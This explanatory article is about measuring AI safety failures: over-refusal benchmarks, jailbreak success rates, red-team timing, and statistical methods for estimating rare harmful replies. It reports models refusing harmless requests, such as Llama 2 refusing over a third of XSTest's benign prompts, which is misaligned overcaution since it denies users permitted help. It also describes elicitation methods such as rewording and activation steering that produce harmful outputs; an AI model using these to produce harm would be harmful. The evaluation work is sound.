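A model could pass every test of harmful requests by refusing to answer anything. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest to detect unnecessary refusals. It contains 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones that resemble them. For example, a model should explain how to kill a computer process but not how to kill a person. In their tests, Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, completely refused more than a third of the harmless requests. Alarming words often seemed to trigger these refusals, regardless of what the user wanted.

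Anthropic uses a similar pair of tests, with harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. It runs them both without a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and with the one from its Claude app:

| Model and setting | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, no system prompt | 96.7% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5, Claude app | 99.2% | 1.54% |
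| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude app | 99.5% | 0.34% |

The app's instructions made both models safer on harmful requests but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. But Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures in the app, so a safer model doesn't have to refuse harmless requests more often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also handled difficult requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

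Some of Fable 5.1's remaining failures on harmful requests are debatable. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

The low refusal rates also leave out a common cause of blocked requests, because Anthropic tested the model without the separate filters that screen messages about hacking and biology. These filters still block harmless security work more often for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5. Anthropic measured this by taking security-related sessions from real use and having a model identify the purely defensive ones. A natural sample is useful here because harmless requests are common, and their real mix determines how much the filters obstruct users.

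### What does a success rate mean without the effort behind it?

An attack that works 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single try, but it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues use 392 because an earlier study compared a method that got 392 replies per request with one that got a single reply. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively, and concluded that the first method was better. Giving both methods the same number of attempts might have removed much of the difference.

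In a related experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 replies to each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak. Under settings that made the replies more varied, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, according to the judge. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but a sophisticated jailbreak may work little better than repeating a plain request.

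Mistakes by the judge can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each give a harmful reply to half of the requests. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports attack success rates of 46% and 60%.

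Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what they want to measure and compare rates only if they measure the same thing. They also recommend checking that the requests are really harmful and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method. A red team that only wants to show that a weakness exists doesn't need to do any of this, since one confirmed example is enough.

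Evaluators can also measure the effort directly. UK AISI timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two models released six months apart. The time increased about 40-fold, which the UK government describes as a change from minutes to several hours. Time is easier to interpret than a success rate because it gives some indication of how much work an attack would take. But the result depends on the expert's skill and luck, and someone who has already broken one model may know where to start on the next.

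A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours. If the team's discoveries came at random at a constant rate, the rule of three would put a 95% lower limit of about 25 hours (74/3) on its average time to find one. The true average could be much longer, but a more experienced team might need much less time.

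## How can the two kinds of test be combined?

Expert red teams can find failures that a random sample would miss, but a count of their successes doesn't show how often users meet those failures. *Stratified sampling* can supply that figure. It works as follows:

1. Experts divide the system's inputs into categories that don't overlap, including one for everything they haven't named.
2. The evaluator counts how often each category occurs in a log of ordinary use.
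3. The evaluator tests each category separately, with far more tests on the suspicious ones than their share of the traffic would justify.
4. The evaluator multiplies each category's failure rate by its share of the traffic and adds up the results.

The estimated failure rate is

w₁ · k₁/n₁ + w₂ · k₂/n₂ + …

Here w₁ is the first category's share of ordinary inputs, n₁ is the number of tests in it, and k₁ is the number of those tests the system fails. The other categories follow the same pattern. The standard error of one term is w · √(r(1 − r)/n), where r = k/n.

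Suppose a category makes up 1 in 100,000 of a chatbot's messages, like the questions about drug doses in the earlier example, and 50 of 5,000 tests in it fail. The failure rate inside the category is 1%, so the category contributes 0.00001 × 0.01, or 1 failure in 10 million messages, to the overall rate. The standard error of this contribution is 0.00001 × √(0.01 × 0.99/5,000) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about 14% of its value. An evaluator using only random messages would need about 500 million of them for the same precision.

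*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to single inputs. The evaluator draws n inputs from a test distribution q(x) that favours suspected failures, then calculates

(1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Tests chosen by an expert can be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use if each result is weighted by p(x)/q(x). Here p(x) is the frequency of an input in ordinary use, q(x) is the probability that the expert's method selects it for a test, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. The mean of f(x)p(x)/q(x) over the tested inputs gives, on average, the true failure rate, as long as q(x) is above zero for every input that occurs in use and makes the system fail. An expert who never tests some kind of input can break this condition without noticing.

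The weights can also make the estimate unstable. Suppose half of 10,000 tests come from the rare category and half from all other messages. A failure inside the category has a weight of 0.00002, while one outside it has a weight of about 2. A single failure outside the category would raise the estimate from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 5,000.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling to test self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The other cars in their simulated traffic normally behaved like human drivers, but a trained program made them drive dangerously at critical moments. The researchers weighted each crash by how likely such driving was in normal traffic, and reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The weights depend on a model of human driving, and data for that model is scarcest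 for the rare manoeuvres that matter most.

Tests can also be chosen without asking experts where a system will fail. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 models that classify program code. Choosing cases that the model was unsure about found failures early. Methods from statistical sampling made accuracy estimates more robust without systematically finding fewer failures. But the results varied between tasks. Most of the models were also wrong at least a quarter of the time, so the study provides little evidence about rare failures.

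### What can spoil the estimate?

Any error in the category's estimated share of traffic makes its estimated contribution wrong by the same proportion. If the category makes up 2 in 100,000 messages rather than 1, its contribution is twice the estimate. With only about ten such messages in a log of a million, the share is uncertain by about 32% (1/√10). Combined with the 14% from the tests, this gives the contribution a standard error of about 35%. More tests would hardly reduce that, but counting the category in 10 million messages would reduce it to about 17%.

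The program that counts the messages must also be extremely precise, because wrongly assigning just 1 in 100,000 of the other messages to this category would double the count.

The experts' cases may also differ from the category's real members. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the rewording that had the highest estimate. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the contrast, and the smallest estimates are rough. Even so, 5,000 similarly worded expert messages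 could give a very misleading failure rate.

A large developer may be able to use real messages instead. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). A category that makes up 1 in 100,000 messages would appear over 25,000 times a day, more than enough for the 5,000 tests. Experts would define the category and judge the replies but wouldn't have to invent the requests. Outside evaluators usually can't use real messages this way, and the logs won't contain attacks that nobody has tried yet.

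The estimate also has to include failures outside every category that the experts named. Suppose the evaluator tests a million random messages from the rest of the traffic and finds no failures:

| Part of the traffic | Share | Tests | Failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named category | 0.001% | 5,000 | 50 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Everything else | 99.999% | 1,000,000 | 0 | At most about 3 in a million |

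The evaluator knows the named category's contribution quite precisely, but the upper limit for the rest is 30 times as large. More tests in the named category wouldn't narrow this gap. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's deployment simulation could use stratified sampling to estimate failures as rare as one in 10 million conversations. They warn that it would still miss risks from a model's new abilities if old conversations rarely prompt the model to use them.

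### How can an evaluator measure rare replies to one request?

A chatbot may answer a request safely a thousand times and harmfully once. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares 5 and 150 replies per prompt on a set of about 5,700 prompts. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe replies stayed at 7.5%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. Five replies per prompt were enough to measure the failure rate across the whole set, but they missed about half of the prompts that produced an unsafe reply within 150 replies.

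Angell and colleagues found an even larger effect with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it replied once to each. After 10,000 replies to each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

To avoid generating so many replies, they applied importance sampling to the replies themselves. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity towards a pattern associated with unsafe replies. They drew replies from this version and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments used only fairly small open models that don't reason before they reply.

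Liu and colleagues kept the original model but changed how they divided computing time among its replies. Their program starts many replies at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones. It copies replies in rare, promising groups and drops some from common groups. When it makes four copies of a reply with a weight of 1 in 1,000, each copy gets a weight of 1 in 4,000. The total weight stays the same, so the estimate is correct on average even if the program copies the wrong replies.

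They tested this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts from one prompt. Over 40 runs of 14,336 stories each, one of the best versions gave estimates averaging 4% above the reference rate, and their implementation of Angell and colleagues' method was 35% too high.

The average across runs looks better than a single run would. Estimates typically varied between runs by more than the rate being estimated, and Liu and colleagues calculate that their method did only as well as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more than those from ordinary sampling would have, so its advantage may depend heavily on the task and the settings.

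Samples aimed at one kind of failure may also be of little use for measuring another. In a test with a different prompt, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after collecting the samples. Under the widest definition, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low, because the unsafe model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Estimates from most versions of the new method were within 3%.

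Rare inputs can be harder to find than rare replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often a random input makes a very small model produce a particular word or symbol, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that searched through possible inputs often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Methods that used the model's internal activity avoided this problem, but one tended to overestimate. That method did best when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety evaluator might want to.

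### Can a small test forecast failures that it doesn't contain?

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures before any test had shown them. They measured each request's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. As a model receives more requests, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise. *Extreme-value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests how fast. The forecast has four steps:

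1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request in a small sample.
2. Convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a much smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000.

If the points lie on a line, the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. If a model that seemed safe on 1,000 requests received 100,000, one of them would probably elicit the dangerous behavior 10% of the time.

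Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence to save computing power.

The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

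In a smaller test that used full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. It correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many requests from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When one option was over 100 times better, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

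All these results assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as later requests. Attackers who learn from earlier attempts break this assumption, as do users who find new uses for a model. The experiments also extended the line over at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would extend it over six, with only ten points to determine its slope.

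Angell and colleagues combined this approach with their estimates that take less compute. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and their forecast was close to the actual result. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. As with AlphaZero's chess fortresses, holding back whole families of rewordings would have been a harder test.

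*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents to make forecasts of their worst failures more accurate. The developer of a more predictable agent would have a better idea of its risk before release, though the agent wouldn't necessarily be safer.

### Can a test adjust its difficulty to the system?

Some methods choose each test case to suit the system being tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for questions that a system passes about half the time. Under the usual statistical model, one question with a 50% pass rate provides as much information about the system's ability as about 25 questions with a 99% pass rate.

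The method places models and questions on the same scale. If a model has ability A and a question has difficulty D, the probability of a pass is

1 / (1 + e^(D − A))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with a question in place of an opponent. The model passes half the time if A equals D, and 88% of the time if A is two units higher.

To set up the scale, the researchers ran nine open-weight models on 500 generated questions in each of four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and keeping to a correct answer under pressure. They ran 40 attempts per question and kept only the questions that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time.

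A new model first answers questions chosen to match its estimated ability. If it is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search combines plain requests with complications, such as a role-play or a length limit, until the model passes about half the time. The reference models then answer the new questions, which places them on the same scale as the original questions.

In trials on the reference models, the search generally gave harder questions to stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The researchers then tested five new models, which fell outside the range of the reference models in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and category. A fixed set can therefore quickly become too easy or too hard.

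The estimates for these models were less certain than their small standard errors suggest. The quick test put Falcon-H1R-7B's ability to refuse harmful requests at 4.9, while the full original set put it at 3.6. Adding new questions to the full set lowered the estimate to 3.3. A model with an ability of 4.9 would pass 83% of the time on a question that a model with an ability of 3.3 passes half the time.

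Using a single scale also assumes that the same questions are hard for all models. The search looked for harmful requests that one reference model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, would refuse 50% of the time, but the scale predicted an average refusal rate of 83% for the requests it found. This model seems to have weaknesses that the others don't share, and a single ability score would hide them.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation delays saturation, but it can't estimate a new question's difficulty if all nine reference models fail it every time. The largest of these models has 72 billion parameters, so testing a much stronger system might require such questions. The ability score also isn't a failure rate in ordinary use, because the search for questions doesn't account for how often users ask them.

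### How can each test guide the next?

Testers can also alternate between natural samples and expert-built cases. When a sample reveals a failure nobody expected, experts work out its cause and write variants to see how far it extends. After the developers fix the system, a fresh sample tests whether the fix works in ordinary use.

OpenAI has carried out the sampling steps for calculator hacking. Its researchers found the behavior in simulated conversations and then measured it in later models' traffic, but the study includes no expert-built variants.

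Neither the work on KataGo's ring weakness nor the work on SMT solvers contains the whole cycle. The KataGo work includes designed variants and new tests of the repair, but it began with an adversarial search instead of a natural sample, and the later tests measured resistance to attack, not failures in ordinary games. Developers of SMT solvers repaired hundreds of bugs that mutated formulas had exposed, but they did not measure how often users had encountered them.

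The rarer the failure, the larger the final sample has to be. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of 100,000 replies, a fresh random sample of 100,000 is enough to show a large improvement.

Such a sample would almost certainly miss a one-in-10-million failure, so the evaluator should instead draw fresh messages from the affected category. If 5,000 of them produce no failures, the rate inside the category is probably below 0.06%, down from 1% in the earlier example. A random sample of the remaining traffic is still useful because a repair can do harm elsewhere. For example, nine rounds of defensive training weakened KataGo's ordinary play.
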